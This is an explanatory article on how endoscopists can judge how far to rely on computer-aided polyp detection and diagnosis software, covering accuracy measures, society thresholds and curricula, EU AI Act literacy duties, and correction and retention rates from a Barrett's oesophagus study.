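# AI literacy for endoscopists: relying on computer-aided detection and diagnosis as far as it deserves

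## What the software shows and what the endoscopist decides

In computer-aided endoscopy, image-recognition software analyses live video from a flexible camera inside the digestive tract and adds its results to the picture on the screen. Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks places where a lesion may be. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) suggests what a lesion is, for example an adenoma. The endoscopist, who steers the camera, still decides what to remove, biopsy or leave, and so has to judge many times in one examination how much weight the software's output deserves. AI literacy is the knowledge and skill needed to make these judgements. Most of the research concerns colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel. A smaller part concerns Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer.

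### The examination and the lesions

In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist pushes the instrument round to the caecum, the pouch where the large bowel begins, then draws it back slowly. Most of the searching happens during this withdrawal. The endoscopist inflates the bowel, washes away fluid and looks behind folds, while the wall keeps moving and a small lesion may cross the screen in a second or two. When something turns up, the endoscopist moves closer and may switch to narrow-band imaging, which uses filtered blue and green light to make the surface vessels stand out. The endoscopist usually decides what to do within a minute, while the instrument is still in place.

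The findings are mostly polyps, growths on the bowel lining that may hang on a stalk, sit as a small mound or lie almost flat. An adenoma is a polyp of abnormal gland tissue. Most adenomas never do harm, but some become cancers, so the endoscopist removes them, and their number and size help set the date of the next colonoscopy. A hyperplastic polyp is an overgrowth of ordinary lining cells. In the rectum and sigmoid colon, the last stretch of the bowel, non-neoplastic polyps of this sort have no malignant potential, according to *Definition of competence standards for optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps*, a 2021 position statement from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE). The endoscopist can leave them in place. A sessile serrated lesion is flat and pale and easily mistaken for a hyperplastic polyp, but it can turn into cancer and should be removed.

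A pathologist normally makes the final diagnosis of a lesion's type by examining the removed tissue under a microscope (histology). Endoscopists can also make an optical diagnosis, judging the tissue type from its appearance on the screen without waiting for the laboratory. CADx helps them make this optical diagnosis.

### What appears on the screen

A computer-aided detection (CADe) system draws a box on the screen. Medtronic's GI Genius shows a green square with a short sound, and Iterative Health's SKOUT shows a blue rectangle without a sound. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's December 2025 clearance of SKOUT, detection pauses when a surgical tool enters the picture and may pause when the light is poor. An icon in the corner turns grey when there is a tool. The other icons in the clearance file stand for active, bypass and error, and none stands for poor light, so a screen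 without a box can mean either that the software found nothing or that detection was paused.

Boxes also flicker. The FDA's May 2026 clearance of GI Genius reports a test on 150 videos containing 338 polyps. The software boxed a polyp in about 60% of the frames that showed one, and it put up a false box in 1.8% of the frames where it should have shown none. Sensitivity per lesion was higher, at 88%, because a polyp stays in view for many frames and the software can miss it in some but still detect it in others. Most false boxes disappeared quickly, with 97 bursts per patient lasting less than half a second and 10 lasting longer.

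CADx adds a label to the box. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, used a version of GI Genius with four possible displays, "adenoma", "non-adenoma", "no-prediction" and "analyzing". The display can change from one frame to the next on the same polyp, so an endoscopist has to form an overall impression of the software's output. The researchers measured that impression by asking each participant what the software's opinion had been and how confident it had seemed. Participants could also answer that they were not sure or had not noticed. "No-prediction" carries no information about the polyp, so reading it as a weak "non-adenoma" would be a mistake.

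The word "non-adenoma" also needs care. When Reverberi and colleagues scored their participants, they counted both hyperplastic polyps and sessile serrated lesions as non-adenomas. The label can therefore be correct by the system's own categories even when the endoscopist should remove the lesion.

### How such a system learns

These programs learn to recognise polyps from labelled images, not from written descriptions. Developers collect a large number of endoscopic images, and experts outline the lesion in each one or attach the pathologist's diagnosis. A neural network, a program with many adjustable numerical weights, takes in an image and produces a score, say between 0 and 1 for "adenoma". The training procedure compares the score with the label and adjusts the weights slightly so that the next score for a similar image is more accurate. After many rounds, the developers fix the weights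 and test the network on images that weren't used in training. They also choose the score at which a box or label appears on the screen. A lower cut-off catches more lesions but produces more false alarms.

The result depends on the labels and the images. The labels come from histology, which is fallible, and the ESGE statement assumes an error rate of around 10% when pathologists distinguish polyp subtypes in routine histology. Bencardino, Lodola and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, describe a "domain gap", in which a network that does well on the sharp, well-framed images of expert centres loses accuracy on the poorer images of routine practice.

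That warning comes from their review of work on Barrett's oesophagus. The condition is the only identifiable precursor of oesophageal adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the gullet, and it advances through low-grade and high-grade dysplasia (abnormal cells that have not yet invaded). Early patches are hard to see, and about a fifth of high-grade dysplasias and cancers are found within a year of the first diagnosis of Barrett's, which suggests that the first examination missed them. CADe marks suspicious areas so that the endoscopist can aim a biopsy or plan treatment. One of the better-known systems, by De Groof and colleagues, used 1,704 images annotated by more than ten experts. Developers have validated most of these tools on high-grade dysplasia and early cancer, as Bencardino and colleagues point out, so the absence of a mark is weak evidence against low-grade dysplasia.

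### Counting right and wrong answers

The usual measures of accuracy are easiest to follow with a made-up example. Suppose CADx or an endoscopist classifies 100 tiny polyps, and the pathologist later finds that 40 were adenomas.

| | Adenoma on histology | Non-adenoma on histology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called adenoma | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Called non-adenoma | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

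Sensitivity is the share of adenomas that were called correctly, 36 of 40, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-adenomas that were called correctly, 48 of 60, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of "adenoma" calls that were correct, 36 of 48, or 75%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of "non-adenoma" calls that were correct, 48 of 52, or 92%. NPV matters most to an endoscopist who is about to leave a polyp in place because of a "non-adenoma" call.

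Sensitivity and specificity describe the reader, but predictive values also depend on the patients. If 70 of the 100 polyps had been adenomas, an equally skilled reader would have called 31 polyps non-adenomas and been right about 24 of them, so the NPV would have dropped to 77%.

The adenoma detection rate (ADR), the standard measure for CADe, is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. A patient with one adenoma therefore counts as much as a patient with six, and ADR cannot be calculated from the table above. The FDA's release on GI Genius used a similar measure, the share of patients with at least one adenoma or cancer, which was 55.1% with the software and 42.0% without it. A high ADR is not evidence that an endoscopist or a program can tell an adenoma from a hyperplastic polyp.

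### Diagnose-and-leave, resect-and-discard

CADx is of little practical use as long as nearly every polyp goes to the pathologist, as happens now. Up to 60% of polyps are diminutive (5 mm or less), and the chance of cancer in one of these is about 1 in 3,000, according to the ESGE statement. Gastroenterology societies have therefore endorsed two ways to skip pathology for diminutive polyps that the endoscopist diagnoses with high confidence. In diagnose-and-leave (ESGE's term is "leave-in-situ"), the endoscopist leaves a harmless-looking polyp in the rectum or sigmoid colon. In resect-and-discard, the endoscopist removes the polyp, records the optical diagnosis and throws the tissue away. Polyps that the endoscopist is unsure about still go to the laboratory, and any polyp with a sunken area should too, whatever its size. In one large series that ESGE cites, 15 of 7,801 diminutive adenomas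 had begun to invade the layer below, and 11 of those 15 had a sunken area.

In 2011, the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE) set criteria for how accurate the diagnosis must be and named them PIVI, short for Preservation and Incorporation of Valuable endoscopic Innovations. *ASGE Technology Committee systematic review and meta-analysis assessing the ASGE PIVI thresholds* (2015) restates them. ESGE found the PIVI criteria impractical for daily work and issued simpler ones for both endoscopists and AI systems.

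| Strategy | ASGE (PIVI) | ESGE |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose-and-leave | NPV of at least 90% for adenoma | At least 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity for neoplasia in the rectum and sigmoid |
| Resect-and-discard | At least 90% agreement with the follow-up intervals that histology would give | At least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for neoplasia |

ESGE is stricter about sensitivity in the first row because the same error has different consequences under the two strategies. If the endoscopist mistakes a neoplastic polyp for a harmless one, the polyp stays in the patient under diagnose-and-leave. Under resect-and-discard it has already been removed, but the next colonoscopy comes later than it should. Mistaking a harmless polyp for an adenoma leads to an unnecessary removal under diagnose-and-leave and an early return visit under resect-and-discard.

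The European figures rest on a vote by an expert panel, helped by a simulation. One of 22 members voted against the first figure and none against the second. The simulation applied fixed levels of accuracy to the records of two groups of patients, and its results show how far the two societies' standards can diverge. Per 1,000 people with at least one diminutive polyp at screening colonoscopy, a reader who correctly identifies 90% of diminutive adenomas and 80% of hyperplastic polyps would leave 324 harmless polyps and 26 neoplastic ones in place, an NPV of about 93%. Among people who had colonoscopy after a positive stool test, the same accuracy would leave 182 harmless polyps and 37 neoplastic ones, an NPV of about 83%. The same reader would therefore meet the American threshold of 90% in the first group but not in the second.

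For resect-and-discard, too, the result depends on the guideline. If a system correctly classified 80% of adenomas and 80% of hyperplastic polyps in the screening group, the follow-up intervals would match those from histology in 95% of cases under the European follow-up guideline and in 80% under the American one. An endoscopist who hears that a system "meets the threshold" therefore needs to know whose threshold, in which patients and under which guideline. The endoscopist also needs to know whether the system was tested during real-time colonoscopy, because ESGE asks for this accuracy there and a test on stored video does not establish it.

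ASGE's first criterion concerns adenomas, while ESGE's concerns neoplasia. The ESGE simulation appears to count sessile serrated lesions as neoplastic, so a CADx label of "non-adenoma" is a poor match for ESGE's "non-neoplastic".

Neither shortcut depends on software. In the ASGE review, experts using narrow-band imaging already met the PIVI thresholds when they were confident, with a pooled NPV of 93%. Even so, uptake has been patchy. In a survey of 808 endoscopists that ESGE cites, 52% said they left diminutive polyps in place if these looked non-neoplastic, but only 15.8% practised resect-and-discard, and more than half worried about legal consequences.

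### Systems on the market and what their labels allow

*Information about the technologies*, from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, lists ten systems, all of which detect polyps. Two of them, Argus and EMIS, were still awaiting a CE mark, the European approval. Four also characterise polyps (CADx): CADDIE (Odin Vision), CAD EYE (Fujifilm), GI Genius (Medtronic) and MAGENTIQ-COLO (Magentiq Eye). A CE mark does not mean that NICE recommends a system, and its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps*, called for more research on using all four to characterise polyps.

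American labels are narrower. The FDA cleared the current GI Genius software for detection under standard white light and states that the device is "not intended to replace clinical decision making". The SKOUT label also covers white light only. Under that label, the gastroenterologist must review each marked area and confirm whether a polyp is there, and must not rely on the system for a diagnosis or treatment recommendations. MAGENTIQ EYE (2026) offers polyp characterisation and size estimates in Europe and describes American availability as a future step. According to *EW10-EC02 Endoscopy Support Program*, Innolitics' summary of the FDA file, Fujifilm's American detection program is for people aged 45 and over, and its contraindications include inflammatory bowel disease and earlier removal of part of the colon.

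These restrictions follow from the FDA's rules for the whole device class. According to the FDA text reproduced by Innolitics, manufacturers must warn users against over-reliance and state that the device is not for diagnosing or characterising lesions. A product's name therefore doesn't reliably show what the software is allowed to do. An endoscopist in Milan using GI Genius may see "adenoma" beside the green box, while a colleague in Boston using the cleared American version sees only the box.

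### When either can be wrong

Suppose an endoscopist with a CADx system finds a 4 mm polyp in the sigmoid colon and forms a first opinion. That opinion and the software's label can each be right or wrong, which gives four possible combinations.

If the endoscopist and the software are both right, the label changes nothing except perhaps the endoscopist's confidence. If the endoscopist is right and the software wrong, the patient does best when the endoscopist keeps the original diagnosis, and switching to the software's is over-reliance. If the endoscopist is wrong and the software right, the label offers a correction, and rejecting it is under-reliance. If both are wrong, and the choice is only between adenoma and non-adenoma, they agree, and either an adenoma is left in the bowel or a harmless polyp is removed.

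Detection has four similar cases. The software may draw a box around a polyp that the endoscopist had also noticed, a polyp that the endoscopist had overlooked, or a fold or bubble that the endoscopist rightly dismisses. A polyp that both the software and the endoscopist miss goes unrecorded.

Reverberi and colleagues could sort their cases into these outcomes because they had histology for all 504 lesions and had asked the same endoscopists for a diagnosis without the label at least two weeks earlier. During a real examination, the endoscopist can see only whether the label agrees with their first opinion. Histology may establish the diagnosis days later if the polyp goes to the laboratory, but there is no pathology report for a polyp that the endoscopist leaves in place or discards.

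## What AI literacy means for an endoscopist, and who asks for it

When the software's label contradicts the endoscopist's first opinion, the endoscopist has to judge which is more likely to be right. Professional societies and EU law both call for users of such software to have "AI literacy", but they use the term differently, and some versions of it would help little with that judgement.

### Knowing about a system and relying on it well

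The fullest account of AI literacy written for endoscopists is a training curriculum that ESGE published in December 2025, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues. They use the term in two ways. When they discuss what to learn before adopting a tool, AI literacy means understanding the fundamental concepts well enough to appraise the tool critically. In a later passage on clinical decisions, it means "a well-balanced reliance with appropriate trust in digital resources". The later passage refers back to the earlier one as though the meaning had not changed.

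An endoscopist can understand how computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) works and still rely on it when she should overrule it. Suppose she attends a one-day course and learns to explain how developers train a neural network, why negative predictive value falls when adenomas are common, and why a test on stored video proves less than one during live colonoscopy. The next morning she finds a small polyp in the sigmoid colon and correctly takes it for an adenoma, but the CADx label reads "non-adenoma", so she changes her mind and leaves the polyp in place. A colleague who has used the same system on 500 polyps, and checked each one against histology, may know when to ignore it without being able to define specificity.

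A written exam can test what the course taught, but reliance shows only in decisions, so judging it requires comparing what the endoscopist decides with and without the software's label. It is also unclear how to teach appropriate reliance. Mori and colleagues found no study, in endoscopy or beyond, that had tested training in how to interact with such software.

*Artificial intelligence literacy and associated factors among gastroenterologists in China*, a 2026 survey, starts from a general definition of AI literacy of the kind used in medical education: the capacity to understand AI systems, interact with them and critically evaluate their output. Its four domains are cognition, ability, vision and ethics. The definition covers more than book knowledge, but it sets no standard for when a user should follow the output. The survey also separates literacy from willingness to use AI. An endoscopist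 may keep the software running all day because they like it, without being able to evaluate its output.

Radiologists have come closer to addressing knowledge of AI and reliance on it together. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, lists machine-learning concepts, critical appraisal, the strengths and limits of algorithms, data and fairness, and "appropriate reliance and oversight" in clinical care. But it reports that training programmes vary widely and have no agreed content.

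The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people "to make an informed deployment of AI systems" and to be aware of the opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition covers people affected by a system, so it includes patients as well as staff. It emphasizes deployment, the decision to put a system to use. An endoscopist could make that decision well and still accept too many of the system's wrong labels afterwards.

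### The ESGE curriculum

The curriculum applies to AI in any part of the digestive tract. It has three phases and six "good practice statements", shown here in shortened form with the share of voters who agreed or strongly agreed.

| Phase | Statement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Preadoption | Clinicians who use AI in endoscopy need basic competency in standard procedures | 93% |
| Preadoption | Endoscopists need a foundational understanding of AI concepts to evaluate and adopt tools | 90% |
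| Preadoption | Educational programmes should improve AI literacy, with practical training on approved systems | 99% |
| Training | Endoscopists should be aware of cognitive biases that harm their interaction with AI | 93% |
| Training | Training should teach endoscopists not to rely exclusively on AI for clinical decisions | 97% |
| Autonomous implementation and assessment of proficiency | Monitor indicators tied to the system's purpose, such as ADR, before, during and after its introduction | 92% |

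Basic competency here includes reading images as well as handling the endoscope. An endoscopist who cannot tell an adenoma from a hyperplastic polyp cannot independently check the AI's label. Mori and colleagues cite studies in which AI helped less experienced endoscopists who already had basic skills, but they concede that no evidence directly supports making those skills a prerequisite.

For the knowledge itself, they suggest five areas:

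- the fundamentals of machine-learning algorithms
- data quality and its role in developing AI
- the interpretation of performance measures
- the recognition of a system's limitations and biases
- the clinical implications

Teaching on data quality, for instance, would cover the domain gap between expert centres and routine practice. Endoscopists should also learn how performance varies across products and cases, and when a system becomes unreliable. ESGE wants gastroenterology societies to run the courses with industry, computer scientists and clinical teachers.

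Mori and colleagues suspect that practical experience with a particular tool may matter more than theory. Their voters seem to have agreed. Of the six statements, the one on practical training with approved systems had the highest agreement and the one on a foundational understanding of AI concepts had the lowest, though agreement was still 90%.

The two training statements deal with reliance. One warns of biases that lead endoscopists to accept too much or too little of the software's output. Mori and colleagues list countermeasures, but many of these, such as fewer false alarms and clearer interfaces, are up to the manufacturer. The other statement, against relying exclusively on the software, is easy to satisfy. An endoscopist who rejected one label in ten at random would meet it without being any better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Mori and colleagues advise against exclusive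 reliance because a clinical decision also involves the patient's history and wishes, which the software does not take into account. They leave open whether a future system that clearly outperformed people would still need a human to make the final decision.

### How ESGE arrived at it, and what it left open

The percentages in the table measure agreement among experts. In February 2024, ESGE invited all its individual members to apply, and approved 25 taskforce members, three advisers from computer engineering and 65 other voting members. In May, the taskforce and the advisers agreed on four clinical questions. The taskforce then searched the literature on each question. It found too few prospective studies to apply GRADE, the usual method of rating the certainty of medical evidence, so it wrote statements of expert opinion instead.

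The vote was a Delphi process, in which experts grade draft statements anonymously and the organisers revise and resubmit any that fail. A statement needed at least 80% agreement to pass. All six passed in the first round, in February 2025, so there was no second. ESGE invited 93 people to vote, including the 25 who had drafted the statements. The others had volunteered for a project on AI training. High agreement is unsurprising in such a group on statements this general, and it is not evidence that endoscopists who follow the curriculum make better decisions.

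Fourteen of the 25 main authors declared interests, mostly fees, research support or loaned equipment from companies such as Olympus, Fujifilm and Medtronic. One co-founded and holds shares in a company that develops AI for endoscopy. The text's call for practical training on approved systems, with industry as a partner, suits these companies. Its suggestion that a unit might withdraw a system if unwanted consequences appear suits them less, as does the evidence it cites that CADe has failed to raise detection in routine practice.

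The curriculum covers five areas, but the minimum technical knowledge endoscopists need "remains undefined". Someone using it to build a course on performance measures cannot tell whether endoscopists need to calculate a predictive value or only recognise the term.

The other gap is when AI should enter an endoscopist's education. Mori and colleagues ask whether it should come at the very start or after the basic skills, but they make no recommendation because there is too little evidence. Yet their first statement requires anyone who uses AI in endoscopy to have basic competency, which seems to rule out the very start.

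The six statements set no pass mark either, although the third phase has "assessment of proficiency" in its name. None of them gives a figure for working with CADx comparable to ESGE's thresholds for optical diagnosis. ESGE adds that its position statements are not rules and do not establish a legal standard of care.

### What the AI Act requires of a hospital

Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has also imposed a legal duty on AI literacy since 2 February 2025. In its *EU AI Act Update* (2025), DLA Piper expected national market surveillance authorities to supervise this duty from August 2026.

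The duty falls on providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and on deployers, who use it under their own authority in professional work. When a hospital runs CADe, the manufacturer is normally the provider and the hospital the deployer. The hospital must therefore support the AI literacy of the endoscopists it employs and the nurses who operate the system. It must do the same for locums, because Article 4 also covers others who use the system on the hospital's behalf. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* gives contractors and service providers as examples. An endoscopist who buys a system for their own private practice is also a deployer.

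Older guides to Article 4 describe a stricter duty than the present one, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the wording on 27 July 2026. The earlier text, which Whittaker quotes in *AI literacy*, required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. They must still take account of people's knowledge and experience, the setting, and the people on whom they use the system. According to the regulation's preamble, a strict obligation did not suit every kind of organisation and weighed most on smaller ones.

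The change removes the requirement to aim for a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments, overstates this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. The earlier wording, "to their best extent", already made effort the test.

For a hospital, this means keeping records of training and awareness programmes, without having to certify anyone's competence, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). The law prescribes no format. *EU Commission AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, guidance that predates the amendment, warned that asking staff to read the instructions for use might not be enough. A hospital-wide online module about chatbots would also be a poor fit for an endoscopy unit, because the measures have to take account of the setting.

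Stricter rules will apply to high-risk systems under Article 26, which requires deployers to ensure that staff have enough training to use them and exercise human oversight, according to AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. The Act classifies most medical AI as high risk, according to *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (El-Sayed, Geelani and colleagues, 2026). But the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Until then, a hospital could probably satisfy the Act with a well-documented course that taught its endoscopists very little about when to overrule the software.

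### What American, British and Asia-Pacific bodies ask for

The American societies, whose positions El-Sayed and colleagues tabulate, have concentrated on what manufacturers should disclose. The American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation for or against computer-aided detection (CADe), and wants more information about algorithms and training data before products go on sale. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE) supports model cards, which are short summaries of a system's training data, performance and monitoring plans. An endoscopist would need some literacy in appraising AI systems to use one.

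The same society holds that clinicians have an ethical responsibility to understand the rationale for AI outputs. No one can literally do that with a CADx system that shows a label and gives no reasons. But an endoscopist can find out which lesions the developers tested the system on and how often it was wrong. The Japanese endoscopy society comes closer to this when it says that users should understand how each tool performs before they use it.

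In Britain, the call for AI literacy comes from individual specialists. El-Sayed and colleagues, who work in English hospitals and at University College London, want endoscopists to understand how developers design and validate AI systems, and to receive education at every stage of their careers. Their table includes no British professional society, but it does include a guideline from the medical journal *BMJ* that recommends against CADe. British endoscopists have no equivalent of Article 4 of the EU AI Act to cite when asking an employer for training.

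The Asia-Pacific position is more explicit about training. *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* (Koh, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports on a one-day conference in December 2023 with experts from 12 countries and regions, plus four experts from Italy, Norway and the United States. One of its ten statements is that colonoscopy training should include the knowledge and use of AI. About 93% of voters accepted it, including a third of all voters who accepted it with some reservation. Koh and colleagues give the number of voters as 23, but their percentages fit 27. They graded the recommendation C, which in their scheme means that the evidence is poor and the recommendation rests on other grounds.

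The evidence they cite is mixed. In a randomised trial among endoscopists in training, the ADR was 57.5% with CADe and 44.5% without it. The first figure was measured with the software running, so it doesn't show what the trainees had learned. In an eye-tracking study, people using CADe misread normal bowel lining more often, and their gaze travelled a shorter distance. Koh and colleagues also report a proposal that trainees first acquire AI literacy, then use AI for feedback and to track their own performance, and start using the more advanced diagnostic features last. This is one possible answer to the question of timing that ESGE left open.

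The panel also stated that AI-assisted colonoscopy needs the engagement of endoscopists and endoscopy assistants "to gain trust". This statement drew the same 93% agreement and the same grade, but on expert opinion alone. Koh and colleagues cite a survey in Singapore in which 31.3% of endoscopists were opposed to using CADe or ambivalent about it, and they argue that nurses' views help a unit to adopt new technology smoothly. Trust is a doubtful aim for AI literacy, because more trust benefits patients only where the software is usually right. The same panel voted that CADx is not yet ready to determine whether a polyp needs removing, so an endoscopist who trusted every label would be ignoring the panel's own advice. Koh and colleagues do also want users to understand the drawbacks, including over-reliance and the loss of skill.

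### What an AI-literate endoscopist can do

Put together, these demands come down to a handful of abilities, roughly in the order in which the work calls for them:

- Before a system goes into use, read its label and validation studies and work out which patients, lesions and imaging modes the accuracy figures apply to.
- During withdrawal, inspect each box, dismiss the false ones, and keep searching just as carefully when the screen shows none.
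- On finding a polyp, form a diagnosis of one's own, and give it up only if the software is likelier to be right about that kind of lesion.
- Notice when conditions make the software less reliable, for example when the bowel is poorly prepared or mucus covers the lesion.
- While learning a new system, practise on that particular product, and compare its labels and one's own diagnoses with the pathologist's reports.
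- Once the system is in routine use, keep track of one's own ADR, report the software's errors, and be prepared to stop using it if results get worse.

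## Measuring whether reliance is well calibrated

An endoscopist's reliance on software is well calibrated if she follows its output when it is more likely to be right than her own judgement, and keeps to her own judgement otherwise. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) apply nearly the same standard to AI systems in general, saying that people should rely on a system where it is more accurate than they are. To check whether an endoscopist's reliance is well calibrated, a researcher has to know what she would have decided alone, what the software showed, what she finally decided and what the lesion turned out to be. Many studies leave out her first opinion, which makes their results easy to misread.

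### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of how people use automated systems, describe trust as the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Trust influences reliance, particularly when a system is too complex for users to understand fully, but people don't always rely on a system as much as they trust it. An endoscopist who distrusts her computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) system may still follow its label on a polyp she cannot classify herself, while a colleague may trust the system but overrule it on a polyp he recognises.

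Lee and See distinguish two ways of relying badly on automation. People misuse it when they rely on it in conditions it wasn't meant for, and disuse it when they reject help it could have given.

Surveys usually measure trust as an attitude, and some do not measure even that. In *Risk Perception, Acceptance, and Trust of Using AI in Gastroenterology Practice*, Goh, Chia and colleagues (2024) surveyed 165 gastroenterologists and surgeons in the Asia-Pacific region and found that 85% trusted computer-aided detection (CADe) and diagnosis (CADx). The questionnaire item for trust was "I am ready to try the method myself", which respondents answered after reading about a colleague whose software had correctly flagged a polyp. The result therefore shows that many doctors would try software they have just heard works, but not how they would respond to a wrong label.

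### Over-reliance, under-reliance and their possible causes

Over-reliance (switching to a wrong label) and under-reliance (rejecting a correction) describe what an endoscopist did, not why. For the reasons, the ESGE curriculum points to four cognitive biases, which Mori and colleagues define roughly as follows:

- **Automation bias** is a tendency to accept too much of the AI's output, often with less awareness of everything else. An endoscopist who assumes that the software will catch every polyp may search less carefully.
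- **Algorithm aversion** is a tendency to disbelieve the AI after seeing it make a mistake, even when its later output is right.
- **Conservatism bias** is a tendency to hold on to established beliefs and resist information that challenges them.
- **Anchoring bias** is a tendency to decide on "irrelevant factors like imaginability" when outside advice is uncertain.

The definition of anchoring is unusual. Mori and colleagues cite Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper on judgement under uncertainty, but in that paper anchoring means starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little, so that different starting points lead to different answers. The paper discusses imaginability separately, under availability, which means judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. The curriculum's example of anchoring is an endoscopist who treats normal lining as a polyp because the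 software has flagged an odd light reflection. This example would fit automation bias equally well.

Tversky and Kahneman's version of anchoring is more useful in the endoscopy room. An endoscopist who sees "adenoma" on the screen before she has formed an opinion may adjust too little from the label. If she has already made up her mind, she may adjust too little from her own diagnosis. Anchoring can therefore lead to over-reliance or under-reliance, depending on whether the label or her own diagnosis came first.

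### Two rates instead of one

Researchers have often measured appropriate reliance by how much correct advice people accept and how much wrong advice they reject. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this counts cases where the advice changed nothing. If an endoscopist takes a polyp for an adenoma and the software then labels it an adenoma, she has accepted correct advice, but she would have removed the polyp anyway.

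Their remedy is to ask people for a decision, show them the advice and let them decide again. The analysis then uses only discordant cases, in which the first judgement and the advice disagree. It yields two rates:

- **Correction rate**: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the system right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Retention rate**: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the system wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

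Researchers call the correction rate "relative AI reliance" and the retention rate "relative self-reliance". Someone who always follows the system has a correction rate of 100% and a retention rate of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. An endoscopist who gives up her first opinion in a random 30% of disagreements will correct 30% of her errors and keep 70% of her correct judgements. The two rates add up to 100% however often she switches at random, so only a sum above 100% suggests that she can tell good advice from bad.

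One rate can improve while the other gets worse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested different ways of explaining AI advice. People who saw explanations with examples corrected more of their own errors than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, but the group who saw examples kept fewer of their correct judgements than people who had no explanation. A researcher who looked only at the correction rate would have recommended the examples and missed the loss of correct judgements.

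This method needs a first judgement made without advice, which is often missing in a live examination because a CADx label can appear on the screen before the endoscopist has settled on a diagnosis. Reverberi and colleagues avoided this problem in their colonoscopy experiment by collecting unaided diagnoses in a separate session. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and in 20 of them people decided before seeing the advice. The evidence is also limited because 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, who may treat advice differently from doctors working in their own field.

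### The Barrett's video study

A trial of software for Barrett's oesophagus provides the data to calculate both rates for endoscopists. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on the diagnostic performance of endoscopists*, Meinikheim, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked 22 endoscopists from 12 centres to judge 96 videos, each 15 to 90 seconds long. Of these, 45 showed Barrett's without dysplasia and 51 showed neoplasia, mostly early cancer. Participants decided whether each video showed neoplasia and, if so, clicked on one spot for a biopsy. The software gave an overall prediction and laid a heat map over any suspicious area.

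The participants watched about half of the videos first without the software and then with it, and the rest in the opposite order. When the software came second, the 16 participants who were not Barrett's experts improved from 68.6% to 75.5% correct. When it came first, they scored 67.5% with it and 67.1% without it. Across both orders, the six experts scored 71.5% without it and 72.7% with it. On its own, the software was right on 81.3% of the videos.

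The reason the order mattered is unclear. The software may help less when it is on the screen from the start, or participants may have remembered its output when they watched the same video again without it, since the trial had no washout period between viewings. No group watched the videos twice without the software, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, used the same data to examine how participants changed their minds. Their table of decisions contains 1,034 readings, each of which is one endoscopist's judgement of one video. That number matches 22 endoscopists each judging the 47 videos that they saw first without the software. (The text of the paper gives 18 non-experts and 4 experts, but the counts fit the original trial's 16 non-experts and 6 experts.)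 The software was right on 40 of these videos and wrong on 7.

| First and final diagnosis | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stayed right | 629 | 50 |
| Wrong, corrected | 86 | 5 |
| Right, changed to wrong | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong, stayed wrong | 154 | 79 |
| Total | 880 | 154 |

The endoscopists were right in 710 readings (68.7%) before they saw the software's output and in 770 (74.5%) afterwards. The software alone was right in 880 (85.1%).

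In 240 readings, the endoscopist was wrong at first and the software was right. The endoscopist switched to the right answer in 86 of them, a correction rate of 36%. In another 70 readings, the endoscopist was right at first and the software was wrong. The endoscopist kept the right answer in 50 of them, a retention rate of 71%.

These rates add up to 107%, not far above the 100% that random switching would give. Endoscopists abandoned their first diagnosis in 36% of disagreements when the software was right and in 29% when it was wrong. They may have been slightly better than chance at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but all the wrong outputs came from seven videos, and one unusual video could erase the difference. Experts corrected a smaller share of their errors than non-experts (28% against 38%) and kept about the same share of their correct judgements (72% against 71%).

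The endoscopists had a seemingly respectable retention rate of 71%, but they also rejected some correct outputs. The software was right in 240 of the 310 disagreements, or 77%. Someone who couldn't tell its good outputs from its bad ones would have done best to follow it every time, even though their retention rate would then have been zero. Schemmer and colleagues make the general point that people should always follow a system that is better than they are on average if its errors follow no recognisable pattern. Judging case by case helps only if they can recognise where the system tends to fail.

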